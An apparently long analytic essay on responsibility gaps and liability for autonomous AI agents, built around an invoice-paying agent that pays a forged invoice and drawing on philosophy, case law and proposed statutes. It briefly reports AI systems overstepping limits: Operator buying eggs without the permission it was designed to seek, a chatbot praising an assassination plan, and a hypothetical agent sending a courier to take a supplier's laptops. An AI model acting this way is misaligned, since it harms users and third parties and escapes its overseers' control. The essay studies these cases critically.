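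An officer who signs to accept responsibility for a machine might never be punished for what it does. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. If a military excuses the people who chose the wrong target, it will probably also excuse an officer who only signed for a machine.

Under this proposal, the manager would tell the supplier, "Blame me." The supplier could reasonably ask, "For what?"

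### Promising to answer

Kiener thinks people can take on answerability instead. If the manager says she will answer for the agent's mistake, she acquires a duty to explain it to the supplier. She may also have to apologize, find out how the supplier is coping and take steps to prevent a repeat. She can take on answerability before or after the harm. Kiener has since argued that many people are strictly answerable for such harms anyway, but the earlier proposal is meant to work even if nobody is.

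A person can create a moral duty just by speaking, for example by making a promise. Kiener borrows an explanation of this from the philosopher David Owens. A promise gives the person who receives it control over what the promiser must do, since she can insist on it or let the promiser off. Owens thinks people have an interest in this kind of control, and that promises are binding because they serve that interest.

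Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest. They want an explanation, but they also want someone to *owe* them one, so that they can demand it or decide they have heard enough. Being owed an explanation gives them a say in what follows the harm. When nobody is already answerable, only a volunteer can serve this interest, so Kiener concludes that people have the power to make themselves answerable. He adds that nobody could reasonably reject a moral principle allowing this, since it helps victims and protects volunteers from blame they don't deserve.

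Kiener restricts this power to people who took part in developing or using the system. A stranger who offered to answer for the payment would have nothing to tell the supplier, and might seem to be distracting attention from the people involved. An answer is more valuable from someone who was close to the outcome or contributed a lot to it. The manager was closer to the payment than the engineers were, but the engineers may know more about why the agent missed the mismatch.

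If the supplier badly needs to know what happened and the manager can easily explain it, she arguably ought to do so even if she hasn't volunteered. Kiener replies that a need doesn't usually give someone a claim on any particular person, since a dozen people might be able to help. Even when someone already has a duty, taking it on makes it more definite. A woman may owe her friend some help with moving house, but once she has promised to come on Saturday, he knows whom to expect and when.

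That reply makes Kiener's power look much like ordinary promising. If the manager promises the supplier a full account by Friday, she owes it one, and no special moral power is needed. The main difference is that a promise to explain doesn't create any responsibility for the payment itself, and Kiener says that a real apology admits such responsibility. It isn't obvious that volunteering creates it either, since the payment was made before the manager said anything. This difference hardly matters for premise 4, because if a promise is enough to give the supplier someone to question, the firm can secure an answerable person without changing the agent.

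She could tell the supplier, "I chose this agent. I will find out what went wrong, and you can keep asking until you're satisfied." *Agents of Chaos* reports that people tend to treat an agent's owner as responsible, but that agents don't reliably behave as if they are accountable to their owner. To keep her word, she therefore needs records that don't depend on the agent's own account of what happened.

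Some harms go unnoticed, so nobody is asked to answer for them. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) discusses harms that build up over many interactions without any one step looking serious, and argues that they are invisible unless someone can trace their causes. Suppose the agent learns to pay small suppliers a day later each month. After a year they are waiting 12 extra days, but no single payment was late enough to complain about, so nobody asks the manager who promised to answer for the agent about the delay.

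### Apologizing without being at fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) thinks that taking responsibility is often a duty and not just a generous offer. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did nothing wrong, but they should still apologize, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up, much as an adult would have to if she had knocked over the gravy while tipsy. If they merely blamed the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

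Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement". Two people are entangled when it is unclear where one's agency ends and the other's begins. Parents, for example, have shaped their child's character but don't control what the child does. Entanglement comes in degrees. A strong connection creates an obligation to take responsibility, while a weak one, such as a citizen's connection to her country's crimes, may give her only a reason to do so.

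Goetze argues that developers are entangled with the systems they build. Even if a system learns its own behavior, its developers chose the training data, defined what counted as success and decided when the training was finished. Their profession also puts them in a good position to foresee problems and fix them. When a system does harm, they should therefore apologize, explain, help to put things right and change the system, even though they aren't to blame. This combines answerability with duties of repair. He prefers this approach to a liability rule or a professional code because it rests on moral expectations people already have.

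An engineer could tell the supplier, "I helped build this, I'm sorry for what it did to you, and we're changing how it checks bank details." This seems right if she built the agent for that firm. But if 10,000 firms use it and each has one bad payment a year, she would have to make more than 27 apologies a day. It makes more sense for her company to apologize while she works on the repair.

Goetze's measure of entanglement also creates a problem. He says a connection is stronger when it matters more to a person's identity. An engineer who loves her work would then owe the supplier more than a colleague who is only there for the salary, even though they wrote the same code. It would be better to base the duty on what people contributed and what they can now do about the harm. That would also assign a duty to the manager, who decided to use the agent and can get the supplier paid.

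An apology from someone who did nothing wrong may not satisfy the supplier, because "I'm sorry, but we took every precaution" can sound like an excuse. The parents' apology works partly because they do something about the gravy. Likewise, the supplier will probably take the manager more seriously if she sends the $40,000 that day, covers the cost of the delay and shows what has changed. The supplier still has an employee to rehire, but most businesses would regard these steps as a decent response to a mistake.

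If a hospital's AI gives a patient a fatal dose, taking responsibility may not be enough for the family, who may want someone to suffer for the death. A doctor might satisfy them by pretending to be at fault, but she would be deceiving them. She can honestly apologize for her part in what happened and answer their questions. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) describes a view of answerability on which blame depends on the quality of a person's answer, including whether she has a justification or an excuse. The doctor's answers may therefore reveal a real fault, for example if she can't explain why nobody acted on three earlier warnings.

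### Can the firm itself be responsible?

Perhaps the supplier can bear responsibility itself, without an individual taking it on. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organizations can bear responsibility that isn't reducible to that of their members. He gives the reasons in more detail in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021). A firm has goals, forms views about the world and acts on them, and economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents.

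List requires a responsible agent to have knowledge, control and moral agency, which is the ability to judge what is right or wrong and respond to that judgment. A dog is an agent but isn't responsible, because it lacks moral agency.

A well-organized firm can have all three. It has people and procedures for deciding what it may do, and outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get a reply. List thinks that holding the ferry company responsible would have filled the responsibility gap left by the capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise. The official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, so the company could have been to blame for more than its employees were individually.

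The invoice case differs because the firm was not sloppy. If the firm's conduct consists only of what its people decided, then the firm was as careful as they were and is no more to blame than they are.

But the agent's work may be part of the firm's conduct too. When a clerk misreads an account number, people say that the firm made a mistake, and the agent now does the clerk's job. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses groups with both people and AI systems as members. If the firm is such a group, then the firm itself had the correct bank details on file, could have refused the payment and failed to notice the mismatch. A woman who sleeps well and wears her glasses can still misread a number, and the mistake is still hers. In the same way, the firm could be somewhat at fault even if no person in it was.

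The firm could then tell the supplier, "We should have noticed, and we didn't," which neither the manager nor the engineer could honestly say. The firm would bear some blame without any limit on the agent's autonomy. But this holds only if the agent's error is like a clerk's oversight. If it is more like the failure of a well-maintained brake, the firm suffered a breakdown and wasn't at fault.

Blaming a firm also has limited effects. The supplier can resent the firm, denounce it and stop doing business with it. But as Champagne and Tonkens point out, fining a company works only because it hurts the people who own it or work for it, and some of them may be blameless. And there isn't always a firm to blame, as when a retired man uses an agent to pay his bills. If agents from five companies interact to cause a harm, the companies don't form a single organization with its own procedures for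 deciding what is right.

List thinks AI systems could also become responsible agents, though present ones don't qualify. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if either the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility, perhaps backed by insurance. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, probably including drug dosing in a hospital but not invoice processing.

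*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that doctors often misdiagnose patients, so banning a more accurate system until it becomes a moral agent would lead to deaths. It also argues that transferring full responsibility to a person who isn't fully responsible is unfair, even if the aim is to fill a responsibility gap. This second argument is strong against transferring blame, but weaker against a rule that a hospital must name someone who will explain what its system did, because explaining a death is a much smaller burden than being punished for it.

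### Hiding behind the person who answers

A firm could abuse such a rule by appointing a director of AI responsibility who has no access to the agent and sending her to apologize whenever something goes wrong. She could tell the supplier about the firm's values but could not explain the payment. She would resemble Elish's moral crumple zone, except that she would have chosen the role.

Kiener's restriction to people involved with the system rules out appointing someone with no connection to it, but it doesn't guarantee that the person appointed has any power. She should be able to read the records, question the engineers and stop the agent. Her appointment also shouldn't excuse anyone else. Kiener suggests that people who deny responsibility gaps could see a volunteer as taking over responsibility from a group in which nobody clearly has much of it. Such a transfer would give a supplier one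 person to call, but it could also help a guilty executive avoid blame. The firm should therefore treat the volunteer as an additional person to question, so that the supplier can still ask who decided to cut the testing budget.

It helps if the person taking responsibility answers for a decision she actually made. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes moving commanders' responsibility from individual strikes to choosing a weapon program and marking a map. Commanders would match each level of machine autonomy to a system's certified abilities and to areas of the battlefield classified by risk, for a limited time. A commander might not know why a drone attacked a particular truck, but she could explain why she let it operate in that area that night. Similarly, the manager could sign a statement that the agent may pay existing suppliers up to $50,000 until the end of June.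 This mildly limits the agent's autonomy, but nobody has to approve payments within those bounds.

### What if nobody volunteers?

Kiener accepts that some gaps will remain if people are free to decline to take responsibility. He thinks declining can be wrong when the harm is severe and nobody else can give a meaningful answer, because it would insult the victim. But someone who has a duty to take responsibility may still decline.

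Organizations can avoid relying on the finance director's conscience by making answerability part of her job. Kiener objects to assigning blame this way, but not to assigning a duty to explain, which treats the person as someone worth talking to and doesn't condemn her. The firm could write that duty into her contract. If the agent pays one forgery per 100,000 invoices and handles 250,000 a year, she would have two or three to explain each year. At ten hours each, that is about 25 hours of work, whereas checking every invoice takes four full-time clerks. A duty to explain is therefore a much cheaper way to secure answerability than requiring approval.

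A contract to take responsibility for a machine works only while someone is in the responsible role. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a scenario in which people come to rely on a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, and still rely on it after its owner has gone. No one would then be able to take responsibility for its decisions, and the people who depended on it might not want to switch it off. Champagne and Tonkens's rule that nobody should deploy a machine unless someone has signed for it could be extended to cover this case. For example, if the finance director responsible for an agent that pays invoices left, the agent would stop paying them until her successor had read its records and agreed to answer for it.

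## Can the law hold deployers liable and leave autonomy alone?

Someone who agrees to answer for the invoice agent may be unable to pay the supplier. Liability law can make a person or company pay without changing how the agent works. This defeats premise 4 of the gap argument only if the law makes someone liable when an autonomous system fails despite everyone's care, and if a liable company is the responsible party that seemed to be missing.

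### The forged invoice in court

If the forger copied a real invoice, the firm has lost $40,000 and, under contract law, still owes the supplier $40,000, because paying the wrong person by mistake does not cancel the debt. It is less clear whether the firm can recover its loss from the developer, or whether the supplier can recover the further cost of running short of cash.

The usual basis for such a claim is negligence. The person harmed must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The developer tested the agent thoroughly and the firm supervised it sensibly, so neither was negligent, and each loss stays with whoever suffered it. Negligence requires much the same kind of fault as blame does, so it leaves a gap in the same cases. It is also hard to apply to AI agents. Haykel (2025) points out in *The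 Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that there are no clear standards for developing and deploying AI, so a court has little to compare a company's conduct with.

Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if she took every reasonable precaution. Courts traditionally apply it to activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives. Paying bills isn't one of them, but a legislature could extend strict liability to AI agents. The firm would then have to compensate suppliers for every mistake, so it would have a reason to consider whether closer supervision was worth the money. The agent pays two or three forged invoices a year. If each costs a supplier an extra $10,000, the firm owes about $25,000 a year, far less than the wages of four clerks, so it wouldn't hire them to check the agent's work. If each cost $200,000, the firm would owe about $500,000,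 and clerks who caught most of the forgeries would save it more than their wages. Strict liability can therefore lead a firm to limit an agent's autonomy where that is worthwhile, even if no rule requires it.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a nurse carelessly gives a patient an overdose, the hospital has to compensate the patient. But the employee must have committed a wrong, and software can't commit one because it isn't a legal person. Courts or legislatures could get around this by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been negligent. Philosophers use much the same test to identify responsibility gaps. A rule based on this test would make the deployer liable when the agent missed a mismatch that an attentive clerk would have noticed, but not when the forgery was perfect.

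Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that the victim must prove a defect but not carelessness. One missed mismatch doesn't show that the agent is defective, especially if human clerks miss more. American courts have tended to treat software as a service rather than a product, though Haykel thinks this may be starting to change. Product liability also generally covers injuries and damaged property, not money lost through a bad payment.

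That leaves the firm's contract with the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, complains that the biggest developers routinely disclaim liability in such contracts. Under current law, then, the firm would pay the supplier's invoice, absorb its own loss, and probably owe little more.

### Blaming the chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the trip. In fact, they had to apply before travelling, and the airline refused to pay. When Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the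 airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's answers accurate, so the case doesn't show that a careful deployer would be liable. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. But it does show that a deployer can't expect much sympathy if it blames the machine.

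California has made this a statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (AB 316), in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), cites Moffatt's case and reports no examples of a defendant winning with this defense. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow.

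AB 316 would stop the firm from using "The agent did it" as an excuse in a Californian court, but the law does not create any liability. The victim would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the firm could still argue that it took reasonable care or present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version because they feared it would exclude such evidence, but the final text expressly allows it.

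That last reply is close to Matthias's argument about machines that learn. If courts accepted that a learning system's mistakes are unforeseeable because nobody can predict what it will learn, defendants would regain, in another form, the excuse that AB 316 removes. But courts usually ask only whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable, and paying a forged invoice is a foreseeable type of mistake for an invoice agent. The defense would be more likely to succeed if the agent had made a less predictable type of mistake, such as reporting an honest supplier to the police.

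### Deciding in advance who pays

Other laws and proposals specify in advance who is liable. The table shows their status in early December 2026, with AB 316 for comparison.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who is liable | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force | Developer, modifier or user, if existing rules make them liable | None |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but not fully in force | The company behind the car answers for its driving; the insurer pays victims first | The car needs authorization to drive itself |
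| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 | Mainly the developer, as manufacturer | None |
| EU's proposed AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Developer or deployer, if at fault | None |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer | Would allow officials to require human oversight |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the user. Before a car may drive itself, the government must be satisfied that it can do so legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", then becomes responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for speeding or running a red light while the car is driving itself. She must take over if the car signals her to with enough notice, and she loses her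 protection if she doesn't. Under a 2018 act, the car's insurer compensates anyone who is hurt and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the 2024 act fully in the second half of 2027.

This is nearly the reverse of Uber's arrangement in Arizona, where the company relied on a driver to catch its software's mistakes. The act does restrict which cars may drive themselves, but the test is how well they drive, and a car that passes may be as autonomous as its makers like.

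The EU's directive covers far more machines. It treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Matthias thought a manufacturer could not be responsible for behavior that a machine learned in use. Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product to be capable of unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this causes. One defense still favors developers of unpredictable systems. Unless a member state has removed it, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

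Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for purely financial losses, so it would help neither the firm nor its supplier. The family of a patient who died of an overdose could use it. They would have to sue the developer, because a hospital that only used the system would not count as its manufacturer, though one that had substantially modified it might.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including against deployers. In some cases, a court could have presumed that a defendant's carelessness led to the machine's harmful output, so the victim would not have had to prove that link. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for EU legislation after recent incidents with AI agents.

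Two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives have drafted the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An agent that hacked into a supplier's computer to check its bank details would be a clear case. An agent that paid a forger might not be, since it did nothing *to* the supplier. The draft would also let a federal body restrict autonomy by requiring companies to maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight".

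American proposals differ on deployer liability. According to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, the proposed AI LEAD Act could make a deployer liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission. The deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, so in practice it would be a backup defendant.

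The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, exempts independent deployers altogether and makes the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable. But it applies only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage, within 12 months. Even if a lost payment counted as property damage, one developer's models would have to pay more than 25,000 forged invoices of $40,000 in a year to reach that threshold.

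Developers can improve a model for everyone who uses it, which is a good reason to make them pay for some mistakes. But deployers decide what a system may do. The developer of the invoice agent might be able to make it better at spotting forgeries, while only the firm can stop it from paying strangers $40,000 at a time. Exempting the firm from all liability would give it less reason to do so. The model bill avoids this by leaving deployers liable under other laws, including negligence law.

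### Compensation without blame

Suppose a hospital's dosing system kills a patient even though everyone took care, and the hospital pays the family $2 million under strict liability. Danaher's retribution gap remains, because the payment doesn't mean anyone did wrong.

Liability is more useful if the family needs someone to answer for the death. In a negligence case, their lawyers can demand documents and question the engineers under oath. But strict liability removes the need to prove fault, so the lawyers have much less reason to ask those questions, and the hospital could pay on the first day without explaining anything. Strict liability may therefore be better than negligence at getting victims money but worse at getting them an explanation. A legislature could require the hospital both to pay regardless of fault and to publish an account of what happened.

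Criminal punishment does express blame, but most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that hire people through gig-work websites. Suppose a manager asks an agent to recover the firm's missing laptops. The agent wrongly concludes that a supplier has them, and it hires a courier to collect some laptops from the supplier's office. A person who knowingly sent the courier to take someone else's property would be guilty of theft. But the courier thought this was an ordinary delivery, the manager never asked for a theft, and the law doesn't recognize the agent as having a mind. Krook calls this a responsibility gap in criminal law.

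The case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows part of the problem. In 2021 he told a chatbot companion that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied, "That's very wise." He was arrested with a crossbow on royal grounds. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. In English law, a person who intentionally encourages a crime can be guilty of it too. Chail was plainly to blame, but nobody was guilty as his accomplice.

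Krook proposes several new offenses. Users who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards would commit a crime of intent. Users and the people whom agents hire would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public. The first offense punishes a real fault. Strict liability is harder to defend for serious crimes, because it would convict careful people, the unfairness Sparrow objected to.

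Britain's Automated Vehicles Act offers a better model. Companies commit an offense if they give the authorities false safety information or withhold what they should have disclosed, and the offense is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act doesn't make an engineer guilty of dangerous driving when a car makes a mistake. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a company had a guilty mind, but the company can escape conviction, even if one of its cars killed someone, by showing that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

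An autonomy limit would also do little to fill the gap in criminal law. If a clerk had approved the collection of the laptops, she would have believed that they belonged to the firm, so she would not have been guilty of theft. Most crimes require more than carelessness, though some, such as the negligent homicide charged after the Uber crash, do not. Under an approval rule, the clerk would be guilty of a crime only if she knew, or at least suspected, that the agent had made a mistake.

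### Harms that nobody can trace

A victim usually has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. Haykel notes that this can be difficult when developers, deployers and users have all contributed to what an agent did. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, but also that it may be impossible to trace an agent's decision to any particular human.

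Causation can be impossible to prove even with one machine and one owner. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 10,000 patients with some illness would die despite proper treatment, and small dosing errors by its AI system raise this to 15. In an ordinary lawsuit, a family must show that the error more likely than not caused the death. For each of the 15 deaths, the probability is only 5 in 15, or one in three. All 15 families would lose, although the system had killed five people. If the errors had raised deaths to 25, the probability would be 15 in 25, or 60%, and every family could win, including the ten whose relatives would have died anyway.

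Lawmakers can make proof easier. Under the EU's revised directive, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the link is likely. Haykel suggests presuming that a developer is liable if its agent departed from published best practice, unless the developer can show otherwise. Neither rule clearly helps when the probability is one in three. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes guarantee funds that would compensate victims when a lawsuit has little chance of success. A fund would help all 15 families, but the hospital would have no reason to fix the system unless its contributions depended on its record.

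American law also divides fault differently from state to state. Suppose the firm sues the developer for its $40,000, and the jury decides that the firm was partly at fault for setting the payment limit too high. By Haykel's count:

- In five jurisdictions, including Virginia and the District of Columbia, the firm recovers nothing if it was even 1% at fault.
- In 12 states it recovers the developer's share, however small. If the firm was 51% at fault, it gets $19,600.
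- In 33 states it recovers the developer's share only if its own share was low enough. If the firm was exactly 50% at fault, it gets $20,000 in 23 of these states and nothing in the other ten. At 51% it gets nothing in any of them.

Requiring human approval can change these shares. Haykel finds that in lawsuits over partly automated cars, the driver's failure to supervise has repeatedly helped manufacturers avoid liability. In August 2025, an American jury for the first time held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, but assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. If the firm has a clerk approve every payment, the developer can likewise argue that the clerk should have caught the forgery. An approval rule may shift liability away from the company best able to prevent the mistake.

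Many losses are also too small to be worth a lawsuit. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without asking, although OpenAI had designed it to seek permission before buying anything. If the same thing happened to 100,000 people, they would lose over $3 million in total, but few would go to court. Regulators or class actions can sometimes deal with such losses, but a cheap refund procedure would probably help more people.

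### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the firm that runs the agent is worth only $50 million, it can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay $50,000 a year. A safeguard that cost $1 million a year and halved the risk would prevent an expected $5 million of harm each year but save the firm only $25,000, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

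Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the point to start-ups that sell automated legal advice. A company with few assets can serve thousands of people at little cost, so a systematic error could do far more damage than the company could pay for. This is more of a problem with AI agents than with most employees, because a small firm can easily run 10,000 copies of an agent but can't employ 10,000 clerks.

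The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a judgment-proof firm has no reason to buy cover for losses it would never pay, so the law has to require it. The insurer then charges the firm in advance for the risk. If the firm must insure against the full $10 billion, and the premium matches the expected loss, it pays $10 million a year. The safeguard would cut the premium by $5 million, so it is now well worth buying. The paper cites evidence that such rules work, including a study by the economist Judson Boomhower, who found that an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas substantially improved the environmental record of small companies.

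The amount of cover matters, however. If the law required only $1 billion, the premium would be $1 million. The safeguard would cut that by $500,000, less than it costs, so the firm would go without it. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the firm had to carry at least about $2 billion of cover. Insurers may be unwilling to provide that much for a risk they can't estimate. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes following the nuclear industry, where the law caps liability to keep it insurable. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes up to a cap, and require them to carry insurance. Somebody else would bear any loss above the cap.

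Insurance can also reintroduce limits on autonomy. An insurer might refuse to cover the invoice agent unless a clerk approved payments above $5,000. Such a limit would have an advantage over a statutory one, because the insurer loses money if it drives customers away with useless checks or omits useful ones.

Another remedy is punitive damages, which a court can award on top of compensation. They normally punish malicious or reckless behavior, but the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using them to make AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophes too large to compensate. When a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add an amount for the risk the company imposed. If the agent had one such accident a year, adding $10 million to each award would make the firm bear roughly the full expected cost. But if such accidents happened once a century,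 the court would have to add about $1 billion, and the firm could not pay that either. Punitive damages can therefore replace insurance only if catastrophes tend to be preceded by many of these smaller accidents.

### Suing the machine

Some writers would make the AI system itself pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares ownerless agents to ships. When a ship does damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims, without anyone having to believe the ship is conscious. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or order someone to shut down its software. Seizing its money might be the only way to recover anything from an agent that kept earning after its owner died.

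Seizing software, though, would achieve less than seizing a ship, which is valuable and exists in only one place. Software can be copied at almost no cost, so seizing one copy would neither raise much money nor stop the others. The agent's bank account would be worth seizing only if someone had put money in it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could end up suing AI defendants with no assets while the companies that profited from them escaped liability. Safeguards such as compulsory insurance might prevent this, but the insurance could compensate victims without making the machine a defendant.

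Krook considers it impractical to hold AI agents responsible for crimes. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would rule out legal personhood for AI models. That may be too strict for an agent that nobody owns, but it is sensible for the invoice agent, which has an owner who can pay.

### What liability leaves for a limit to do

The law can hold a company liable for ordinary mistakes without limiting autonomy. Current law doesn't always do this when everyone was careful, but legislatures can change that with strict liability, or with vicarious liability that treats software like an employee. If premise 4 is about who pays, it is false for the invoice agent. If it is about who deserves blame, neither rule helps, because both make people pay whether or not they were at fault.

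The case for limiting autonomy is stronger where liability fails. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules have an advantage over lawsuits when those who cause harm could not pay for it or would probably never be sued. The deployer of an agent that helps run a regional power grid might be unable to pay for the damage from a failure, and the deployer of a dosing system might never be sued if victims' families can't prove what killed them. Money is also a poor substitute for a life, so a hospital that could compensate every family should still prevent the deaths it reasonably can.

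Even then, a limit on autonomy could depend on where liability falls short. A law might let firms with enough insurance run a dangerous agent unsupervised, and require human approval only from the rest. Where harms can't be traced, the law may need to require better records before it restricts autonomy, because a doctor who approved each dose could tell no better than the hospital's statisticians which patients would otherwise have survived.

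These limits all apply even when there is no responsibility gap. The $50 million firm could be liable for the whole $10 billion, and its managers might be to blame for running such a risk. The victims would know whom to sue, but they would recover at most 0.5% of their losses.

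## Is safety a better reason than responsibility to limit autonomy?

Someone who wants to limit an AI system's autonomy may simply fear what it will do. If a hospital's dosing system kills patients whom a pharmacist would have saved, that is reason enough to have a pharmacist check the doses. The hospital doesn't have to show that nobody would be responsible for the deaths, or that involving a pharmacist would make someone responsible. An argument from safety therefore doesn't need premises 1 and 2 of the gap argument.

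### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, propose giving up the idea of a responsibility gap and looking at control instead. They argue that when a machine does harm, either nobody deserves blame, or designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the idea of a responsibility gap is self-contradictory. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame any human. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, but nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

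This refutes their definition but not every version of the worry. Nobody in a village without a doctor has a reason to call the village doctor, but lacking one is still bad for the village. People who worry about responsibility gaps can similarly argue that it is bad when nobody deserves blame, without claiming that blame is fitting.

The proposal about control doesn't depend on that argument. A control gap is a lack of the human control needed to prevent harm, whoever turns out to be responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say a machine has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the "moral control" it should have or imitate, which is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. Today's machines probably lack this ability, but engineers can build them to behave as if they had it, or let people correct them when they fail to. In practice, a machine has a control gap if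 it exposes others to an unacceptable risk.

A control gap does not depend on whether harm occurs. A drunk driver has one as soon as he starts the car, even if he gets home safely, while a sober driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes has none. An inspector can therefore look for control gaps before anyone gets hurt, whereas a responsibility gap arises only once there is a harm to answer for.

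Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the people who build and regulate machines have a duty to close control gaps, and they describe four ways to do it:

- make the machine a real moral agent
- give people meaningful control over it
- add safety barriers that prevent mistakes or reduce their effects
- restrict where it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas

Some of these do not limit the agent's autonomy. The firm could hold each payment to a new account for a day, which would give it time to cancel a bad one, and the agent would still decide what to pay.

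The case for limiting autonomy then depends on how much harm the limit prevents and how much it costs. The firm faces an average of 2.5 forgeries a year at $40,000 each, so a perfect check would save it $100,000 a year. That is less than the wages of the four clerks the check would require. A single clerk who read 240 of each day's 1,000 invoices and caught every forgery she read would save about $24,000 a year.

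Safety can also be a reason not to limit autonomy if a machine causes fewer harms than human operators would, as in Sparrow and Howard's argument against human driving. A limit based on safety should end when human involvement no longer reduces harm, but one based on responsibility could remain however good the machine became.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they say that a control gap must be due to a failure by the people behind the machine. Suppose the invoice agent pays any bill that contains a certain rare phrase, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. Once forgers discover the phrase, the risk is far too high, but nobody has neglected a duty. The agent has a control gap for which nobody is to blame, so the old problem partly remains. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, keeps versions of both ideas, which he calls "epistemic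 responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Still, the firm should switch the agent off at once, whether or not anyone is to blame.

### A safety case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for limiting autonomy because of its risks. They divide AI systems into five levels according to how much the AI model controls. At the first level, the model only produces text. At the second, it chooses between paths in a program; at the third, it selects tools and how to use them; at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop; and at the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. They oppose only the fifth level, which they describe as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints".

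Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values. Some effects are mixed; for example, an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful but may also replace workers. They conclude that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create security breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

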